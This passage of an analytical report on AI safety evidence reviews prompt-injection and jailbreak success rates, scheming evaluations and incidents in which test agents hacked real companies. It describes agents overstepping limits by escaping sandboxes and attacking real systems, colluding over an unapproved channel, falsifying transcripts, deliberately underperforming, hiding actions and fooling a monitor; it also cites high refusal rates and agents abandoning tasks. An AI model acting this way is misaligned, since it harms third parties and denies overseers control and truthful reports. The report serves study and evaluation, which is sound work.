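Kaur extends the formula to skilled attackers by replacing the two harm rates with two success rates. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a red team succeeds against an unsafe model, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. A success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by *q*<sub>1</sub>/*q*<sub>0</sub>, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>).

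If the team succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, a single success makes the odds that a model is unsafe nine times higher, and a single failure makes them nine times lower. One such failure is as informative as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a 0.1 percent harm rate. If the team succeeds against 90 percent of both kinds, neither result helps show whether the model is unsafe, though a success may still reveal a fault that needs fixing.

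A high attack success rate is a poor measure of a test's quality. To show that a test can distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, a company would have to try it on both. Kaur says that developers routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability, but almost never publish how often their tests detect it. Those models could supply that detection rate, *q*<sub>1</sub>. The corresponding rate for safe models, *q*<sub>0</sub>, is harder to measure because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptably safe.

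The estimate of *q*<sub>1</sub> can also be wrong if the target recognises a test and behaves better during it. The reference model would then fail as expected while the target passed, and the clean result would be weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

### Security firms' tests of other developers' models

In early 2025 Cisco, which sells networking and security products, tested R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Cisco reported that all 50 of its attacks succeeded.

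R1's safeguards did very little against this attack, which succeeded on all 50 prompts. Fifty is a small sample, but if the prompts were drawn at random from a larger set, the 95 percent lower bound on the success rate for that set would be about 94 percent. If the true rate were lower, 50 successes out of 50 would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

The bound holds only for that set of prompts and that attack method. It does not mean that 94 percent of all harmful requests would succeed, or that R1 would give harmful answers to people who weren't trying to get them. Whether R1 was unusually weak depends on how other models performed on the same prompts and method. The test measured safeguard failures rather than misaligned behaviour.

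The security firm PromptArmor has since built *FrontierBreach*, a more ambitious test, this time of prompt injection. It gives models from several developers long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds and recommending a trading strategy. The attacks aim to cause serious harm, including data theft and ransomware, and the firm generates them from real attacks it has seen. PromptArmor lists deterministic verification as part of its method, which should avoid some of the judging problems that Chouldechova and colleagues describe, because whether a file left the system is a matter of fact.

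PromptArmor promotes the benchmark by its high attack success rates against models from every provider, and calls it the only known benchmark to succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A success against a model that had resisted every other benchmark is useful because it proves that an attack is possible. But by Kaur's reasoning, high rates against every model are not a merit in themselves, because a customer choosing between models needs to know how much they differ. A firm that sells protection against such attacks also has a commercial reason to prefer a test that every model fails.

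### Prompt injection in system cards

Anthropic has published unusually detailed prompt-injection rates in its 2026 system cards. VentureBeat noted that the Claude Opus 4.8 card, unlike other developers' cards, gave separate rates for each setting in which the model works.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. In February, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent.

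Those figures also show that the attempts were not independent. If every attempt in every scenario had a 17.8 percent chance of success, the attacker would have reached a success rate of 86 percent after ten attempts. The actual rate was still lower than 86 percent after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much easier to break than others.

Repeated attempts can reveal differences between models that a single attempt misses. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) includes a benchmark run by Gray Swan with 19 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded 0.1 percent of the time against each of three Claude models. With 100 attempts, the rates were 4.8 percent for Mythos 5, 6.1 percent for Mythos Preview and 9.6 percent for Opus 4.8.

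Anthropic warns that benchmarks built from fixed attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also uses attackers that adapt. For coding, it uses a Gray Swan tool called Shade, which makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. For the browser tests, professional red teamers supply the attacks, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The table combines results from the June card and the July card for Claude Opus 5. All the models reasoned at length before acting and had no additional safeguards.

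| Model | Coding: attempts that succeeded | Coding: scenarios broken | Browser: attempts that succeeded | Browser: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.0% | 0 of 40 | 5.9% | 19 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

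Only about 45 of the 8,000 coding attempts against Opus 5 succeeded (0.56 percent), but they broke 13 scenarios, almost a third of the total. The rate per attempt is closer to the risk from an attacker who gets one chance, while the share of scenarios broken is closer to the risk from a persistent one. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know exactly what system they face, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch. Those are fair reasons to treat the scenario figures as pessimistic.

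In another respect, the coding figures may be optimistic, because Shade trained on an earlier set of models and then used the same attacks against the newer ones. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in the training set, so Anthropic warns that its higher rate is not directly comparable with the others.

Small differences in these tables can easily be noise. When Anthropic turned on additional safeguards for Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The safeguards probably did not make the model more vulnerable. In some scenarios the attacker went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, and Anthropic found the difference was not statistically significant.

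Mythos Preview withstood all 8,000 coding attempts, 200 in each of 40 scenarios. Attempts within a scenario are not independent, so it is safer to count the result as 40 scenarios with no successful attack. Even if those 40 were a random sample, an attacker might still break up to 7 percent of similar scenarios.

Anthropic's currently deployed safeguards cut the share of browser attack attempts that succeeded against Mythos 5 from 29.7 to 6.5 percent, a higher rate than for its predecessors. The company then developed stronger safeguards, and no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The improvement is real, but Anthropic built these safeguards in response to results from the same 129 scenarios, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks the company has not yet seen.

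### The order reverses for GPT-5.6

The July card also compares Claude with other developers' models on a different Gray Swan benchmark, whose attacks came from a red-teaming competition. Opus 5 did best. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark, the strongest model from another company. A single try against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's model, succeeded 3.1 percent of the time. Because all the models faced the same test, this comparison is much better than comparing figures from two companies' separate tests. Anthropic left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the direct comparison because that model had taken part in the competition.

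OpenAI has published its own rates for the three versions of GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August figures, which put the versions in the opposite order.

| Version of GPT-5.6 | Gray Swan: success within 15 tries | OpenAI: average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

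A customer relying on Gray Swan's test would choose Sol, while one relying on OpenAI's would choose Luna. Both sets of figures may be correct, because the tests used different attacks, scenarios and numbers of tries. OpenAI's three rates are within one percentage point of one another, while Gray Swan's highest is more than twice its lowest. Gray Swan's ranking is therefore more convincing as a guide to how the versions would resist a persistent attacker who uses attacks like those in the competition. Neither test shows which version is safer in a particular company's product.

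OpenAI also reports that Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of "direct" prompt injections. In those tests the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, so the attacks are closer to jailbreaks than to the hidden instructions in the resignation email. Sol failed about 75 times as often in OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions, so quoting the 0.05 percent figure as its prompt-injection rate would understate that risk.

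Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes. But when tested as an agent without the usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. A model can therefore become better at resisting instructions hidden by a third party while becoming more likely to help a malicious user.

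Anthropic reports its alignment tests, which cover what models do unprompted, separately.

### Thousands of copies of the same attack

Companies collect successful attacks partly to train their models to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that a larger collection may not produce a more secure model. The study tested two published tools that train a model to write prompt injections.

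The researchers first ran both tools against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39 percent and collected 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, rewarding the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection.

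Finally, they attacked both copies with three methods that were not used in training either one. Two of these methods repeatedly rewrote their injections, making about 250 attempts per task. The most successful method hijacked 47.5 percent of the test tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5 percent against the copy trained on the smaller one. Because both copies were trained, the comparison does not show that training on the larger collection was worse than no training.

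He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing the same attacks. Once a tool learns that it can fool the model by claiming the user's task is already finished, it can collect rewards by using that trick on task after task. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but those measures are based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their tool could satisfy its variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

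To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection worked, then grouped the descriptions into basic techniques. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques found so far could explain a set of unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B. PISmith's score stopped rising after the early rounds and sometimes fell. Both tools kept adding injections but found few new techniques.

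The evidence for repetition is fairly good, but there is less evidence that it weakened the trained model. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the headline result comes from only 40 tasks, with 19 hijacked in one case and 11 in the other. The researchers picked those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates apply to known weak spots. If the two results came from separate samples, the difference would fall just short of conventional statistical significance.

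The larger collection also gave worse results in three of four setups, which combined two models with two training methods. The evidence is weaker than this count suggests, because outside the headline case the results differed by only one or two tasks. The safest conclusion is that thousands of successful injections do not guarantee a stronger defence. Testers should report how many different techniques they found as well as how many attacks.

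The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, earns an extra reward when a successful injection uses a technique that is not yet on the list. It scored about 0.60 on the unfamiliar attacks. After the researchers combined it with a new training method, attackers that kept rewriting their injections hijacked at most 10 percent of the 40 tasks on the three resulting models tested this way. Because both the attack collection and the training method changed, it is unclear from that result alone how much the variety of attacks contributed.

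The study also measured whether the trained models could still complete ordinary tasks. An agent that gives up whenever a document looks suspicious will have a low attack success rate but be of little use. In one setup, Llama-3.1-8B was hijacked on only 15 percent of the test tasks after training, but it completed just 15 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 40 percent. With PIPETTE's training, Zorz reports, Qwen3-4B completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 62 percent it completed before.

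## Evidence about misaligned behaviour in models

A tester looking for misaligned behaviour gives the model a job instead of attacking it. The tester either leaves a forbidden shortcut open or makes the job impossible, then watches what the model does. In one such test, the model can get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it. It later faces a high-stakes problem that the tool would solve much better, and nobody tells it to break its promise.

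NVIDIA could give OpenAI the exact steps of its Codex attack, but a tester who sees a model break its promise in 12 of 100 runs has found a tendency, and the figure applies to that model in that situation. The developer can't patch a tendency, but can retrain the model and measure again. A lower rate could mean either that the model behaves better or that it has become better at recognising the test.

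Codex hid a change from its user because it was following instructions in an attacker's file. Microsoft's red team listed deception as something it did not yet know how to probe. The most detailed public tests of what models do unprompted come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interrupted the tests. OpenAI usually left Claude's reasoning on, so the model wrote text to work through a problem before it answered.

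Most of OpenAI's tests covered other things, such as jailbreaks, keeping a password secret and making up facts. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. They made few errors but were less useful than OpenAI's models, which answered more often and were wrong more often.

The tests of "scheming" did cover misaligned behaviour. OpenAI designed 13 scenarios with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. One is the promise to the supervisor. In another, the model gets an impossible programming task, and the testers check whether it claims to have finished. They record whether the model takes the wrong action and whether it lies about it afterwards.

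OpenAI ran each of the 13 scenarios 100 times per model and averaged the scheming rates. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning than without it, at about the same rate as o4-mini. Overall, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models schemed at almost the same rate, even though OpenAI had developed the scenarios to expose scheming in one of its own earlier models, o3-mini. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports average rates below 25 percent for all the models.

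Such an average doesn't show how scheming is spread across scenarios. A model that always schemes in three of the 13 scenarios and never in the rest averages 23 percent, as does a model that schemes in 23 percent of runs in every scenario. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model never schemed. A model that never schemed in 100 runs of a scenario could still have a true rate of up to about 3 percent in that scenario.

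The models' reasoning differed more than their scores. When o3 planned to deceive, it usually wrote so openly. In one run, it chose questions to get wrong deliberately because it had learned that it would lose some of its abilities if it scored too high. Opus 4 was less explicit. After getting round a limit on its computing budget, it planned an explanation that would avoid admitting what it had done, but it didn't call this lying. Searching the models' reasoning for openly stated plans to deceive would therefore catch o3 more easily.

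Both models sometimes wrote that they were probably in a test, which may have changed how they behaved. OpenAI also warns that the scenarios are deliberately extreme, that it knows its own models better than it knows Claude, and that the rates are not estimates of misbehaviour in real use.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for self-preservation, whistleblowing, flattery of users, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine oversight. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary, reports that o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures and that no model was egregiously misaligned. The summary lists o4-mini among the more worrying models, but Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that it was in line with Anthropic's own models. The main worry about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was that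 they helped with harmful requests, which is a safeguard failure.

### Alignment assessments in system cards

Anthropic includes an alignment assessment in its system cards. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists evidence from trial use of the model, a review of cheating during training, an automated audit and tests by outsiders. In the audit, one AI model invents situations and simulates the people and tools in them, while the model under test responds. Anthropic says it uses this auditing tool to red-team its models. However, its published research on why misaligned behaviour develops comes from its Alignment team, not the Frontier Red Team that searches open-source code.

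Much of each verdict compares the model with earlier ones. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin, but also said that it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model the company had released. Both can be true, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. In June 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview, about as aligned as Claude Opus 4.8, and better aligned than all its other models. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported no new concerning alignment properties and repeated that Claude Fable 5, which shares a card with Mythos 5, posed "very low" alignment risk.

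Six days after the July card, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and two other models had broken into real organisations' systems. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited uncertainty caused by the incidents, and nothing in its routine assessments had prompted the change.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic is too confident in some of the card's verdicts. It says that reading a model's reasoning misses whatever the model does not write down, that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic estimates, and that the AI graders come largely from the same family as the models they grade. The paper praises Anthropic's honesty about the card's limits and does not conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

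### OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its security team had detected and stopped the intrusion. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible. It had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks to measure their full ability. The models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on the benchmark.

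OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and the next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face's announcement. The company told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. A week later it added that the models had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. It was notifying the owners of those services.

The first statement said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, reports that in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not realise how significant this was, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests a few days later.

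OpenAI also allowed an outside investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

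Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work. But they thought the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

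The agents' own reasoning is the strongest evidence of misaligned behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help the other agents. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the channel at the height of the attack soon took part. Some refused, and one wrote that the others' conduct was clearly unethical and that it would not join them.

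Agents also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the falsification was meant to fool the scoring program, not people. That matters for judging the agents' motives, but a person reading an altered transcript would still be misled.

### Anthropic's four cases

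OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all such tests that day, and had found three incidents by July 24. On July 27 it notified Irregular, the firm whose test environment it had been using, and contacted the three affected organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

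Anthropic had searched 141,006 runs but missed some that also had internet access. It found a fourth incident in August, while it was collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training and found no other case as serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which it published on September 9, covers all four incidents.

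The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because someone had misconfigured the environment. The instructions also did not say which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
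| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information | Almost always treated the machine as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Wrote that the company was real, but assumed the exercise included it |
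| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security firm's database | Repeatedly explained the signs away |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Investigated at length, reached the wrong conclusion, and later stopped when it recognised a real company |

In July Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now says the models were misaligned in two ways: they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and they recklessly pursued the task even when others might get hurt.

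The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each result from the incident without the surrounding context. These copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1 percent of its actions.

The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that its surroundings were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of replays, about as often as before. It abandoned publishing only when told outright that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays.

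Instructions also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time three turns later.

The internal research model looked better at first, and in July Anthropic cited the model's decision to stop as one reason for cautious optimism. But when the researchers replayed that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs, so the original outcome may have been luck. It behaved much better when its instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, always doing so within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task did not work.

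Anthropic found no sign that Claude hid its actions, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond the exercise, an important difference from the OpenAI case. But Mythos 5 may not always have given an honest account of itself. When researchers asked about possible harm, the model acknowledged it in 13 percent of ordinary answers but in 27 percent of answers they described as private notes. Tools that try to read a model's internal state gave weak hints of the same mismatch, but Anthropic treats these as inconclusive.

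### Other companies' models

Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that its models had also reached the internet during hacking exercises. In one test, according to OpenAI, a model attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target, much as Opus 4.7 had.

On August 3, the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI about the July tests in which models had used real outside services. It had identified 19 events, of which GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two and another company's models for the rest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. The September assessment does not cover this case, though Anthropic says it will assess those transcripts too.

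Two other developers, Meta and Google, have confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Neither case has a public analysis as detailed as those of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

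### Misconfiguration or misalignment?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thinks these incidents are mainly about containment, and argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* adds that neither company's models would have hacked anything without prompting.

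Several facts support this view. The testers had told the models to break into systems and had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic's models had also received false information about the internet. With proper isolation, none of Anthropic's four incidents would have happened. Opus 4.7 also responded to clear rules. In replays, it acted against the real company 69 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent after the researchers added a notice forbidding access, and never after an explicit instruction from the operator.

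Models responded differently to the same setup, although a faulty setup should affect them all in much the same way. Anthropic gave several models the record of the Mythos 5 incident up to the moment of decision. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 percent of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent, and Opus 5 in all of them. The situation also matters, since Opus 5 almost always went ahead when it took over from the internal research model at a similar point.

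The UK tests are also hard to explain as a misconfiguration, because the institute provided internet access on purpose. Its instructions named the networks that the models could attack and several systems they could not. The instructions were still incomplete, because they did not explain how the models could use the internet.

Misconfiguration explains how Anthropic's models could reach real companies, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 carried on despite the evidence, or why hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack they recognised as wrong. These two cases are the clearest examples of misaligned behaviour. The behaviour of Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 is closer to negligence, since both treated their targets as part of the exercise without checking.

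OpenAI now calls its models' behaviour misaligned and identifies four contributing patterns: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company for still treating the problem as mostly prosaic. Prosaic measures do help. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But the underlying tendency remains, and it matters wherever those protections are missing, as they were in the company's own tests.

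### Finding misalignment by accident

The AI companies designed these exercises to measure how well their models could hack, not to test alignment. But the exercises combined an impossible task with an open route to real systems, which is very close to the kind of temptation an alignment tester would set up. They were also more realistic than most alignment tests because those systems belonged to real companies.

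Anthropic's regular audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The company has since built one, along with a test in which a model doing ordinary technical work cannot finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Anthropic reports these results:

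| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The June card rated Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8, but in the new hacking exercise Mythos 5 committed severely harmful acts about twice as often. The comparison is a little unfair to the June assessment, because Anthropic built the exercise around behaviour it already knew Mythos 5 had shown. The two columns also rank the models differently, so a model's score on one kind of temptation is evidently a poor guide to its score on another. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave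 its sandbox, but by Anthropic's own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried more often.

The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the automated auditor actively tries to bring out bad behaviour and nobody knows how often a real user's task would create similar conditions. Every model that did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise had written that its surroundings were fake in some way. The models were right this time, but acting on that belief is still worrying because Mythos 5 had written the same thing when it was wrong.

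The real incidents also do not establish how often a model attacks a real company when it gets the chance. The six runs that Anthropic reported in July are about one in 23,500 of those it had reviewed, but calculating that rate requires the number of runs in which a model had found a real system, which Anthropic has not published.

Better measurements might have changed which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. The company had trained two versions, one of them on tasks that rewarded only accepting that the job was impossible. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

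Accidental evidence is also easy to miss. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its old transcripts, where the earliest case dated from January. Without the announcement, Anthropic's cases might have stayed unnoticed for much longer.

Automated monitoring might not have caught them. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, itself a Claude model, over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

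## Company rules on which AI flaws may be reported

Companies publish rules on which flaws outsiders should report, which ones earn a reward and which ones the company will not consider. These rules are useful evidence of what a company counts as a flaw, because every report it agrees to accept takes staff time and sometimes money. Some companies run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports within a published scope, while others run a vulnerability disclosure programme, which accepts reports without paying.

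### What 264 vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors' policies on reporting flaws. The researchers, from the University of Edinburgh, took the vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner and searched company websites, the main bounty platforms and the wider web for each vendor's policy. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 vendors (36 percent). They may have missed a few reporting channels, but an outsider would probably miss them too. Another 40 percent of vendors ran a bug bounty, 16 percent accepted reports without paying, and 8 percent offered only a contact address.

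In their policies, 48 vendors, or 18 percent, mentioned AI flaws, as did about half of the companies that supply models. The researchers recorded 140 mentions of particular types of flaw and whether the vendor accepted or excluded each one. The table shows some of the results. "System-level flaws" are those a vendor defines by their effect, such as one customer accessing another's data. Model extraction means stealing a model or copying what it can do.

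| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-level flaws | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are easy to misread, because each is a share of the mentions of that flaw and not a share of vendors. Three vendors explicitly accepted jailbreaks, which is 27 percent of the 11 mentions but only about 1 percent of the 264 vendors. One more acceptance would have raised the 27 percent to 33. (The paper's introduction gives 17 percent for hallucination, but its own counts give 14.)

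A vendor may also accept reports of flaws that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI flaws, but the company had fixed one that let a prompt injection run code.

To justify exclusions, eight vendors said the flaw had no demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said nobody could reproduce the problem reliably. Two, including OpenAI, said they could not fix such problems directly. Most of these objections would apply to misaligned behaviour, since it may appear in one run out of a hundred and has no patch. None of the 17 types of flaw the researchers name describes a model acting against its user's wishes when no attacker is involved.

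### How vendors differ

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles: proactive, silent and restrictive.

The 46 proactive vendors tell people what to do with an AI flaw. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, invite reports of AI flaws and explain how they judge them. Another 29, including Amazon and NVIDIA, mostly add AI products or AI flaws to their ordinary lists of what people may report. The other eight, which at the time included OpenAI, offered a form or an address for AI problems but no reward.

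The 115 silent vendors accept reports but do not mention AI. The label "restrictive" is misleading for the remaining 103, because only seven of them refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel, and many of those may just be young companies that have not set one up.

Company policies have lagged behind research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for flaws in language models.

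To see whether the policies match real problems, Piao and colleagues looked at about 320 incidents involving these vendors in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 percent of the incidents, and misinformation 15 percent. Together, these content problems account for 41 percent, or 47 percent by another count in the paper, which makes them the largest group but not the majority the paper claims. Only about 5 percent of vendors accept reports about them.

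The size of this mismatch is uncertain because the database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are much more likely to hear about a chatbot that spreads falsehoods than about a security flaw that a vendor quietly fixed. Piao and colleagues want vendors to track false or offensive answers through dedicated safety channels and share the data with researchers. They don't recommend that vendors pay for every such answer, and the mismatch doesn't imply that vendors should.

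### Google's line between content and security

In October 2025, Google launched a separate bounty programme for AI flaws. Its largest base award was $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. That award was for attacks that changed a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Gemini or the AI features of Google Search. Google also paid for attacks that leaked sensitive information or stole a model's parameters. Bonuses could raise a single award to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

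Google excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. It said a reward programme was not the right format for "content-related issues" and asked people to report them through the feedback functions in its products.

Google seems to exclude only some prompt injections from its rewards. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three, sending only content violations elsewhere. Excluding every prompt injection would make little sense, because hidden instructions are an obvious way to change someone's account or leak their data. Google has also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. A researcher could therefore earn a reward for hijacking another person's assistant, but not for talking their own assistant into writing something offensive.

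That distinction works less well for alignment. If an assistant deletes a user's email without any attacker involved, the user loses just as much as in an attack Google would pay for, and the problem is what the assistant did, not what it said. Google may have been thinking only of models that say undesirable things, but under the 2025 rules a researcher who found this kind of deletion could not count on a reward.

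An older Google rule excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that anyone could find online (Google, 2023). This rule is easier to defend because reporters must show what the AI adds to the danger.

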